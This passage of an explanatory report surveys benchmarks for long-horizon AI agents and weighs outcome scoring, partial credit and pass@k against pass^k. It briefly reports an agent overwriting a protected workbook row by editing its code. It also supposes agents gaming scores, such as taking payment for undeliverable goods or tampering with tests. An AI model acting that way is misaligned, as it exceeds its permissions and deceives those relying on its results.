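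In the same tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best with an average of 69.75%, and GPT-5 scored 52.31%. Claude's scores ranged from 36.7% on one paper to 92.75% on another. Both models are now old, and current agents would probably score higher, but neither OpenAI's September table nor Anthropic's November one includes PaperBench.

The 2025 PaperBench scores are not a good baseline either, because they come from a stricter test. The best model then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on the full version, which grades the submitted code, runs it, and checks whether the results match the paper. Liu and colleagues describe a judge that grades only the code.

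MLE-bench, another OpenAI benchmark, needs no judge because it uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent receives the competition's description, a set of training data with answers and a set of test data without them. In the original setup, it has 24 hours and one graphics processor. It can try any number of models before submitting a file of predictions. The grader scores that file against the hidden answers and checks where the score would have placed among the human entrants. In a competition with more than 1,000 teams, a bronze medal means finishing in the top 10%. In 2024, the best agent, built on o1-preview, earned at least bronze in 16.9% of the competitions.

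RE-Bench, which METR released the same year, has no pass mark at all. Its seven tasks are pieces of research engineering, such as making a training script run faster or finding how best to divide a computing budget between a model's size and its data. The agent gets working but mediocre code, a machine with powerful graphics processors and, in most tasks, a program that it can run at any time to see its score. METR rescales the final result $s$ as

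$$\frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{start}}},$$

so that the code supplied at the start scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. If the starting code gets 20 on the task's own measure and the reference gets 60, an agent that reaches 50 scores 0.75. An agent that beats the expert scores more than 1.

METR also had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per task, the best 2024 agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high. METR later added the seven tasks to the suite it uses to estimate time horizons.

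Vals AI tests agents on five tasks in which they do language-model research on their own. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 ranked first with 35.03% at a cost of $1,481, and Opus 5 scored 32.10% at a cost of $1,886. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. A model can therefore score near 75% on scientific terminal tasks and still produce work that a research employer would not accept.

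### Why software came first

A developer who wants to reward outcomes needs a way to check results, an environment that can be reset, and enough attempts to learn from. All three were easy to get for software tasks.

SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems extracted from the public record of software projects. It could use existing tests because, each time a project fixed a bug, its developers had saved the code before the fix, the code after it and a test that distinguished the two. PaperBench needed a new marking scheme for every paper. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this by having an agent write the rubrics from each paper and its official code, which gave them thousands of training tasks, but the quality of the reward then depends on how well that agent understood the paper.

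Code is also easy to copy and reset. If an agent deletes half a repository, the harness discards the container and starts another from the same image. Liu and colleagues' system can run more than 10,000 containers at once and stores over 25,000 images. But if an agent files a bad travel claim on a company's live claims system, the approver is notified, and a reset can't unsend that message.

Short episodes matter just as much. With 10,000 containers, 10,000 attempts of 15 minutes each take 2,500 machine-hours and can finish in 15 minutes, if the model can serve them all at once. Attempts of 12 hours each take 120,000 machine-hours and half a day. Liu and colleagues considered training on complete PaperBench attempts infeasible, so they cut attempts off early, for example after two hours, and raised the limit in stages. Even then, so many attempts ended at the same time that the judge model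 became a bottleneck. A test suite would have caused much less delay, since it usually runs in seconds or minutes and needs no language model.

None of this exists ready-made for office work. Before an agent can practice the travel claim, someone has to build copies of the mailbox and the claims system, fill both with believable records, and write a program that checks the five conditions.

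## Benchmarks of computer use, office work and business

WebArena, released in 2023, tests agents on copies of several everyday websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-sharing site. The copies run on the designers' own servers, where an agent's actions cannot affect real customers. The agent gets a request in plain language and works through the pages in a browser. When it stops, a program checks its answer or the site's records, depending on the task. In a comparison of earlier benchmarks with their own, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) list WebArena as having about 800 tasks of a few minutes each. In the original tests, the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%.

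OSWorld did the same for a whole desktop in April 2024. The agent sees screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard to operate ordinary programs such as LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. The median task takes a person about two minutes. One task is to fill an image's background layer with green and leave the object layer alone. Epoch AI found that only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 steps and 5% more than 50. One of the longer tasks, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104 steps.

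When OSWorld launched, the best model completed 12% of its tasks and people completed 72%. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a corrected version, and by August 2026 Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a specialized agent at 90.2%. Agents can now do most two-minute desktop tasks. These scores are weak evidence of whether they can file the Leeds travel claim, where the work is spread over several applications and an early mistake can remain uncorrected to the end.

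### OSWorld 2.0

The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a person 48 times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld, and about 70% of the 2.0 tasks take more than an hour. XLANG Lab accepted only tasks whose parts depend on each other, as in the earlier travel budget example, so the 50 separate claims would not qualify.

The agent receives a request and a desktop with someone's work already in progress, including open documents, old messages and forms from previous months. The environment has desktop programs and 31 websites that XLANG Lab hosts itself, such as an e-mail service, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal. Names, dates and amounts are consistent across all of them unless a task requires a conflict.

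A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks, taking ideas from tutorials, Reddit discussions and their own jobs. Other methods worked less well because workers who filled in questionnaires rarely gave enough context, and tasks proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic files, unrelated operations strung together and loopholes in the scoring. The tasks were therefore carefully selected rather than randomly sampled from office work.

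In ten of the tasks, the situation changes while the agent is working. In one, a purchase-order task, the agent records approved purchases in a workbook. A chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one colleague's approval.

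Another six tasks have missing evidence or a contradiction that only the user can resolve. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts, so the agent can get what it needs by asking. In an application for a visa document, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking for the missing financial evidence. These tests are realistic, but with only six tasks, one extra success raises the completion rate by 17 percentage points.

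The checker compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. Programs do most of the checking, but a model judges things like whether an edited image looks as requested. The model's verdicts account for about 12% of all points and at most half of the points for any single task.

Each task went through three rounds of auditing. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring program, two people independently did the whole task by hand, and several leading agents attempted it so that the auditors could see what they tried. The auditors looked for errors in both directions. A checker that looked only at the waypoints of a walking route, for example, would also accept a driving route, and a rigid one might reject a correct answer over harmless formatting. (Audits of other benchmarks have found many such errors, which a later section takes up.)

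Claude Opus 4.8, the best system at launch, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit on average, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per task and was only five points behind on partial credit, but it completed just 13.0% of the tasks.

Completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison finished any that take more than 163 minutes. But even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, agents found 44% hard and only 11% easy. (These percentages match 4/9 and 1/9, so the group may contain as few as nine tasks.) One problem was a booking site with a moving pop-up window. The agent could see the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. A person has no trouble with this, which is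 one reason human working time predicts difficulty less well here than for software tasks.

Scores have risen a lot since June, although the test has changed too:

| System | Version of the benchmark | Tasks completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular Sai | 2.0 | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August 2026, offline subset | – | 72.6% |
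| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August 2026, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline subset | – | 89.3% |

The middle three rows come from Steel.dev, a site that collects leaderboards and warns that Fable 5.1's run used modified tasks and grading. The last row is from Anthropic. In the same table, Fable 5.1 scores 83.5% on version 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra scores 79.5%, each six or seven points higher than on version 2.0. Version 2.1 is therefore probably a little easier, and the safest comparison is between the two Fable models on that version, where the gain is about six points.

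The 89.3% score is a share of the available credit, not of tasks finished. Fable 5.1, for example, earned 77.9% of the credit but finished 41.7% of the tasks. Epoch AI charts only the share of tasks finished, which requires every checkpoint in a task to pass.

Speed has improved as well. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of realistic delays, while GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 and scores lower. The median person takes more than an hour and a half.

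### Customers and toolkits

Many business agents call tools that read and change records directly, instead of working through a screen. They often do this while talking to a customer. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released tau-bench in 2024 to test this kind of work.

The agent works for a shop or an airline. It receives a written policy and tools for using the company's database. A language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as wanting to return one item and exchange another. A person could handle the conversation in a few minutes. When it ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced and checks whether the agent told the customer any facts they needed. An agent that grants a refund the policy forbids fails, even if the customer sounds satisfied.

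GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the original tasks and scored even lower on pass^k, which requires success on every one of several attempts. A successor, τ²-bench, added telecom support tasks in 2025. In these, the customer also has tools, and the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a phone's settings because it can't change them itself. GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the telecom tasks at the end of 2025, so they no longer separate the best models.

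Tasks that involve a wider range of software are harder. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2026) introduced Toolathlon, a benchmark with 604 tools in 32 applications, from Google Calendar to the database service BigQuery. An agent might have to monitor a company's database for anomalies and write a report that follows the operating manual. The applications start with plausible data, such as a course with dozens of enrolled students. Each of the 108 tasks has its own checking script.

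These tasks average only about 20 turns, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model at publication, completed 38.6% of them. Agentpedia later listed Claude Fable 5 at 61.7% and Opus 4.8 at 59.9%. Agents have 604 tools and work with unfamiliar data, so they can go wrong early by choosing the wrong tool or misreading a record.

### Professional deliverables

In all of these benchmarks, somebody could write down in advance what the records should look like. This is much harder to do for a legal memo, a floor plan or an animation.

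For OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, experts from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the accompanying files. The model must produce a finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, that takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation then compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A few months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

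Expert judges are too slow and expensive to grade every new model, let alone every attempt in a training run. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, therefore runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which a model compares the work of two AI systems. It converts the results into chess-style Elo ratings. Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1853 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1711 on the second version. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable should win about 69% of their comparisons. These ratings rank the two models but don't measure whether a client would have accepted either one's work.

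Comparisons and checklists can also rank models differently. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work in Anthropic's November table, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 meet almost the same share of the rubric's criteria, 61.5% and 61.2%. But Opus 5.5's Elo rating is 131 points higher, which implies that it would win about two in three comparisons between them. The judge evidently responds to something the rubric leaves out, which could be better judgement or just nicer formatting.

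The Remote Labor Index measures more directly whether a client would accept the work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with about 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the freelancer's.

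The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9, reached 41.3%. Most of that rise is recent, since Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Opus 5.5 21.3%. Fable 5.2 still fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test. The two results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a brief written for an outsider, while an employee's task may rely on things everyone in the office already knows.

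### Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues designed Agents' Last Exam to test professional work without human judges. Its 1,490 tasks span 55 fields and are based on projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. To be included, a task must end in something that a program can check, or that a judge can check against an unambiguous rubric.

The rule excluded the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could say objectively whether an agent had succeeded. In an acceptable version, the agent must reproduce an existing game in a particular program. The checker runs both games with the same inputs and compares their maps, characters and events. Reviewers send a proposed task back for redesign if the only way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks right.

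This makes the grading inexpensive and repeatable, but it removes a large part of the job. A client who commissions a game usually wants a new one, and the developer has to decide what would be fun. A high score would therefore show that agents can do demanding technical work to a specification, but it would be somewhat weaker evidence that they can do the profession.

The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with the necessary software installed. It can read an input folder and write to an output folder, but the expert's reference files stay hidden until grading. Many tasks have a condition that the output must meet before any other quality counts. For example, if the agent is preparing instructions for a machine tool, the checker first looks for collisions, and a single collision gives a score of zero even if the finished part would have been accurate. When a model must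 judge the output, as with a video clip, it answers narrow yes-or-no questions and a program adds up the answers.

Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three overlapping tiers. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, had these results:

| Tier | Tasks | Full passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

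No system in the main comparison passed more than one task in the hardest tier. Only 3.8% of all runs reached the five-hour limit, so the limit does not explain this result. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in the Claude Code harness to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Because they lacked specialist knowledge, agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used the proper software.

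Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7% on version 1.1, while the best overall pass rate in the original paper was 24.0%. The new version may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the same generation of models has also improved a lot on the Remote Labor Index.

### A year in business

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses Sutton and Barto's distinction between episodic tasks, which have an end state, and continuing tasks, which don't. Filing a travel claim is episodic because it ends when the claim is submitted, while running a shop is continuing. To score a continuing task, benchmark designers end the run after a fixed period and count the money.

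Vending-Bench, which the startup Andon Labs released in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by e-mail, orders stock and sets prices, over as many as 2,000 messages. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 steps, and some of its suppliers try to cheat the agent. The score is the money in the bank at the end. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000.

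A language model plays the suppliers in both versions, which makes the score less reliable. The same offer can get a different answer in another run, and a persuasive agent may talk a supplier into a price that no real business would accept. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, a program decides every price and whether to accept each offer, and a language model only puts the decision into words. Customers follow a fixed formula based on price, season, promotions and the shop's reputation.

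The agent starts with ¥100,000 on a simulated Chinese marketplace and can run up to four shops. Nearly every use of its 18 tools takes up part of a simulated ten-hour working day. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, and writing to suppliers takes 30. A year produces far more text than fits in the model's context, so the harness deletes the oldest text as the context fills up, but the agent can keep 20 notes that are not deleted. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are frauds who charge for worthless memberships, deliver too little or send defective goods.

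There is also a delay between spending money and earning it back. In one example, 40 units of an accessory cost ¥2,447 on the day of the order, and the first cash comes back on day 16. A reward based on each day's bank balance would therefore penalize the agent for buying stock, even when the purchase was good. Counting assets at the end of the year avoids this problem but gives only one figure for thousands of decisions.

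Eighteen models each ran the business five times. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money, an average of ¥1,431,425, about 14 times what it started with. The best model with downloadable weights was Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at ¥416,252. Alibaba's Qwen team built both that model and the benchmark. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Even a profitable shop can go bankrupt, because an episode ends after ten days with a negative bank balance, even if the agent has revenue in another account that it hasn't withdrawn.

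GPT-5.6 Sol made the most profit but ranked 16th of 18 models at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet its profit was only middling. Most models also didn't seem to learn much from experience. Over 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 showed no clear sign of getting better prices as the year went on.

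If the owner wants only profit, GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness hardly matters, because the final sum already accounts for its losses to fraud. An owner who wants to avoid swindlers altogether would need another measure. The cut-off also gives an agent optimizing only for the score little reason, in the last days of December, to protect a reputation that will mostly affect next year's sales.

The benchmarks compare as follows, with lengths in human working time unless the table gives another unit:

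| Benchmark | Typical length | What the judge inspects | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Minutes | The answer or the site's records | Program |
| OSWorld | 2 minutes; about 30 agent steps | Files and application settings | Program |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours; often over 300 agent steps | Final state, against about 27 checkpoints | Program, with a model for 12% of points |
| tau-bench | A conversation of some minutes | The database and required facts in the replies | Program |
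| Toolathlon | About 20 agent turns | The result in the applications | A script for each task |
| GDPval | About 7 hours | A document or other finished product | Experts; a model in GDPval-AA |
| Remote Labor Index | Hours to days | A complete freelance project | Human evaluators |
| Agents' Last Exam | Hours to weeks; agents get 5 hours | A product, often against a hidden reference | Program, with a model for narrow questions |
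| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated year; 3,000–6,000 agent steps | Money in the bank | Program |
| E-Commerce Bench | A simulated year; 1,000–4,000 agent steps | Total assets | Program |

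## What counts as the outcome and how it is scored

The outcome of an episode can be a row in a database, a legal memo or a year's profit. Each needs a different kind of checker, and each kind tends to fail in a different way.

### Five kinds of outcome

In office and customer-service tasks, the outcome is usually a system state, such as the records in a claims system. The checker compares the records with what they should contain. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that company policy allowed only one correct final database. To find ambiguous instructions, they ran an agent more than 40 times on each shop task and examined the tasks it rarely passed. The comparison works however the conversation goes, but it misses anything that leaves no trace in the records. For example, policy required the agent to get the customer's confirmation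 before a return, but an agent that never asked could still get full marks.

If the outcome is a file or a program, a test suite usually checks it. Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs tests on the code, trained models, formal proofs, music scores and engineering drawings that agents produce. It first copies these outputs into a separate container, which blocks many ways of tampering with the tests and lets the maintainers regrade old attempts after correcting a test. Test suites are unreliable when they depend on something the instruction leaves out. In an example from Anthropic, a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail.

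Other tasks end in an answer. One task in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The simplest checker compares the reply with a stored answer, but it can reject a correct answer in a slightly different form. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, the stored answer to one question was 96.124991…, and the grader marked 96.12 as wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's score there rose from 42% to 95% after this and other faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness.

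For the simulated shops, the outcome is an accumulated value, and the checker is a ledger that adds up the money. The score depends on what the ledger includes. If it counts cash but not debts, an agent can raise its score on the last day by taking payment for goods it can't deliver.

The fifth kind of outcome is acceptance by a person, which is what matters for a report or a set of slides. People can measure this by comparing two products, as in GDPval, but one product wins even when neither is usable. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 100 tasks that take investment bankers five hours on average. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Grok 4 on 98% of them, yet bankers who rated the models' work separately found none of it fit to send to a superior unedited.

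The other way is to have a judge model mark the work against a rubric, as in PaperBench. Lau and colleagues' rubrics have 150 items on average, with weights from 1 for "nice to have" to 10 for "critical". Their judge matched the bankers' marks 88.2% of the time, while the bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. The quality of the rubric matters. Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, had three judge models grade the same 92 attempts to turn a design into a working web page. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.46 with rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with rubrics written by experienced engineers.

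A rubric can also give too much importance to a minor requirement. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that settled the budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. The request asked for the files, so these were not grading errors, but most people who wanted a place for dinner would have been satisfied with most of the failed attempts.

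### Three choices in designing a score

Scoring an agent involves three separate choices: whether the score depends on results or on steps, whether the checker runs during the episode or after it, and whether the score is binary or graded. People who object to pass-or-fail scoring often call it "outcome-only" grading and propose partial credit instead, which confuses these choices.

An agent that files a correct travel claim but leaves an empty duplicate behind meets four of the task's five conditions, so a binary score gives it 0 and partial credit gives it 0.8. Both scores depend only on the final records, so partial credit for the final state is still outcome scoring.

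A checker can also inspect results before the episode ends. *ClawMark* (2026) simulates office work over two to six working days and checks the e-mail, calendar, files and other records after each day. In one insurance task, the agent must not approve or reject a claim before the fire department's final report arrives. A check only at the end could easily miss a premature decision, because a decision should have been made by then.

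A benchmark can also grade the steps after the episode. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tests agents on hacking challenges and afterwards uses the record of each attempt to award points for milestones, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold on the target machine. This is practical because each challenge has only one route to the solution. The travel claim has several, so a fixed list of milestones would penalize an agent for finding a shorter route.

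| Benchmark | What the score depends on | When the checker runs | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Results | After the episode | Binary |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Results | After the episode | Graded, with full passes also reported |
| *ClawMark* | Results | After each simulated day | Graded and binary |
| *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* | Milestones along the way | After the episode | Graded |
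| *LH-Bench*, process score | Steps | After the episode | Graded, 1 to 5 |

### A dense reward that arrives once

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench shows why it helps to consider these choices separately. Li and colleagues describe its scoring as a dense reward, a term that usually means frequent feedback during an attempt. The benchmark's 46 tasks include reproducing experiments, repairing a robot's mapping software and playing games. An attempt averages 239 turns (which the paper calls episodes) and 89 minutes.

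Each task has a small set of subtasks. When the attempt is over, a program gives each subtask $k$ a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}.$$

The weights $w_k$ are equal unless the designers want the final goal to count for more. Some subtasks are pass-or-fail, such as getting a server to respond on the right port. Others can earn partial credit, for example based on how close a reproduced measurement is to the original. If an agent scores 1 and 0.6 on two subtasks of weight 1, and 0 on a final goal of weight 2, its reward is $1.6/4 = 0.4$.

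The program runs once, at the end, and checks only evidence in the final container, such as files and test results. The agent gets no reward during its 239 turns. This is a terminal outcome reward, like a pass-or-fail one, except that $R$ can now be a fraction such as 0.4. It is dense only in the sense that it can take many values. It measures the agent's progress more finely, but a trainer would still have to work out which turns helped. The separate subtask scores would help with this, but the formula merges them into one number.

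Li and colleagues ran 17 models once on every task, for a total of 782 runs. Only 50 runs (6.4%) met the passing threshold of 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 (62.8%) made partial progress that a binary score would have recorded as zero. Only 3.2% of runs scored a perfect 1.0, so about half of the passing runs still had something wrong.

The best model tested, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks and had an average reward of 0.51. The test included no Claude or GPT-6 generation models, so the best current agents would probably do better.

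Li and colleagues argue that ranking models requires a dense reward. They have a point on tasks this hard, since ten of the 17 models never got a perfect score and a strict binary score can't separate those ten. But with one run on each of 46 tasks, small differences in average reward could easily be chance, such as the gap between GLM 5.2 at 0.32 and GPT-5.4 at 0.27.

Another way to avoid ties is to choose tasks that models sometimes finish. Terminal-Bench 3.0 reports only pass rates, and the best model at its release passed 34.4% of tasks. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was 12.7 percentage points, compared with 4.9 on version 2.1.

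Partial credit is more clearly useful for showing why agents fail. About four in five unsuccessful runs hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working, and most of these were far from finished. In 14 other runs, the agent stopped early with a reward of at least 0.75. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues attribute such early stops to poor self-checking. That may be right, but the task's instruction may also be unclear about the work the agents left out, since seven models stopped at nearly the same point.

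### Why Odysseys replaced the single verdict

*OSWorld 2.0* adopted partial credit because a binary score gives zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that misses a final check. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) adopted it because a single verdict on a long attempt was often wrong.

Jang and colleagues built 200 web tasks, many of them from people's real browsing histories. In one, the agent has to find ten knee surgeons in New York, list them in a spreadsheet and leave each surgeon's profile page open in a tab. The tasks run on live websites, so the designers can't query the sites' databases to check the results. Some earlier live-website benchmarks gave a judge model the whole trajectory and asked for a single pass-or-fail verdict. Jang and colleagues instead split each task into an average of 6.1 requirements, and their judge sees every screenshot and action and marks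 each requirement separately. The judge can give credit for something that happened along the way and is no longer visible at the end, so this isn't pure outcome scoring.

To test the method, people marked 120 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement with the human marks, measured by kappa, was 0.51 for a single verdict, 0.79 for marking individual requirements, and 0.85 for passing a task only if it met every requirement.

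The last of these is a binary score. Jang and colleagues mainly show that it is a bad idea to ask a judge one broad question about a long attempt, although they present their results as a case against pass-or-fail scoring. A judge that answers six narrow questions can produce a good binary score. The size of the improvement is a little uncertain, because the human graders marked the same requirements as the new judge, which probably put the single-verdict judge at a disadvantage.

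Partial credit showed progress that counting only full passes would miss. On the 109 hard tasks, Opus 4.6 averaged 53.2% on the rubric but fully completed only 11.0% of the tasks. However, the rubric gives no partial credit within a single requirement. One task is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, and one of its requirements is an itinerary with a game at every stadium. An agent that finds games for 29 gets no credit for that requirement.

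### What four-fifths of a claim is worth

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. It gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, and considers this agent meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. It is better for the developer, but the customer gets no refund in either case.

The travel claim has the same problem. If the agent enters the wrong cost code and gets everything else right, it meets four of the five conditions, but the finance department may reject the claim and not pay the employee the £320. Vidgen and colleagues therefore put only essential requirements in their rubrics and count a task as complete only if the agent meets all of them. The best model in their test, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of the requirements on an average task but passed only 24.0% of attempts.

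Work can score well on a long rubric despite a fatal error. Lau and colleagues found that even work scoring above 95 out of 100 could be unfit for a client. Suppose a rubric has 150 items with an average weight of 4, for a total of 600 points. If one critical error loses 10 points, a financial model with a disastrous mistake can still score 98.3%. The best model in their test, GPT-5.4, met slightly more than half of the rubric criteria, but it met every critical requirement on only 2% of tasks.

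Some benchmarks deal with this by combining the two methods. *Bank-World* (2026) gives partial credit but sets the whole reward to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. *DeliverBench* (2026) adds points for good work, subtracts them for specified faults, and checks for fatal errors separately. *ClawMark* weights its most serious prohibitions heavily, so an agent that breaks one loses a lot of credit but can keep the rest.

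The value of partial work also depends on how easily someone can finish or correct it, so two products with the same partial score could differ in usefulness. If a report is missing its last chapter, the user can see that and write it. But if one figure in a large spreadsheet is wrong, the user may have to check the whole spreadsheet, which could take as long as redoing the work.

Strict scoring has a weakness too, because the pass rate depends on how many requirements the designer writes down. Suppose an agent meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average partial credit would be 95% however many requirements a task had. But it would pass 63% of tasks with nine requirements, as in the restaurant task, 25% with 27, the average in *OSWorld 2.0*, and about one in 2,000 with 150.

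A partial-credit score also depends on the rule the designer chooses, and is hard to interpret without knowing that rule. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) calculates partial credit in three ways for web tasks that have several checkpoints, each with several checks. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and an agent passes both checks at the first and four of the eight at the second. It has completed one of the two checkpoints, so one version gives 0.5. Averaging the share of checks passed at each checkpoint gives 0.75, and counting all ten checks equally gives 0.6.

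Reporting both a strict and a partial score takes almost no extra work because the same checks can produce both, as in *ClawForge* (2026). In *ClawMark*, the highest partial score was 75.8 out of 100 and the highest rate of complete success was 20.0%. The complete success rate matters more to a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, while partial scores are more useful to a developer comparing two weak agents. Vidgen and colleagues also suggest that the share of requirements met can be more informative for training, because it rewards progress on tasks the agent can't yet complete.

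### One success in k tries, or k in a row

All of these scores grade one attempt. Two other measures summarize repeated attempts at the same task. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all $k$ succeed is pass^k. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ each time, independently, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

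For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, over four tries:

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - 0.3^4 = 99.2\%, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}4 = 0.7^4 = 24.0\%.$$

The same agent looks almost perfect by one measure and unreliable by the other.

In practice, nobody knows $p$ exactly. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, run each task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contains only successes:

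$$\widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs, 35 of the 210 possible groups of four runs are all successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 16.7%. Substituting the observed 70% into $p^4$ would give 24.0%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average when there are few runs. The estimate of pass@k is the share of groups of k runs with at least one success. Each estimate is then averaged over the benchmark's tasks.

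That averaging matters, because an agent with a 70% average may not have a 70% chance on every task. If it always passes seven tasks out of ten and never passes the other three, both measures are 70% for any $k$. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and the simple formula:

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | $k$ | pass@k | pass@k if all tasks were equally hard | pass^k | pass^k if all tasks were equally hard |
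|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Koc and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 75.1% | 94.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2, Vidgen and colleagues | 23.0% | 8 | 40.0% | 87.6% | 11.0% | Below 0.001% |

Retrying helps much less than the simple formula predicts, and models succeed on every run much more often than it predicts. This fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of the same model on the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

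Whether pass@k or pass^k is more useful depends on whether anyone can recognize a successful attempt. A programmer with a good test suite can run an agent four times and keep a version that passes, so pass@4 fairly describes what the programmer gets. Four attempts at the travel claim in the live system could leave four claims for the same trip, and someone would have to work out which one was right. A company that wants an agent to file such claims every week therefore needs one with a high pass^k.

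## The argument for rewarding outcomes and not steps

A developer could grade an agent on the final state of a long task and still train it with a reward for every step. The argument against doing so has six premises:

1. A long task can be done in many acceptable ways.
2. Judging single steps is expensive and unreliable.
3. Rewarding steps can change what the agent pursues.
4. One reward at the end is enough to learn from.
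5. A checker can judge the final result reliably.
6. The checker's conditions capture what people want.

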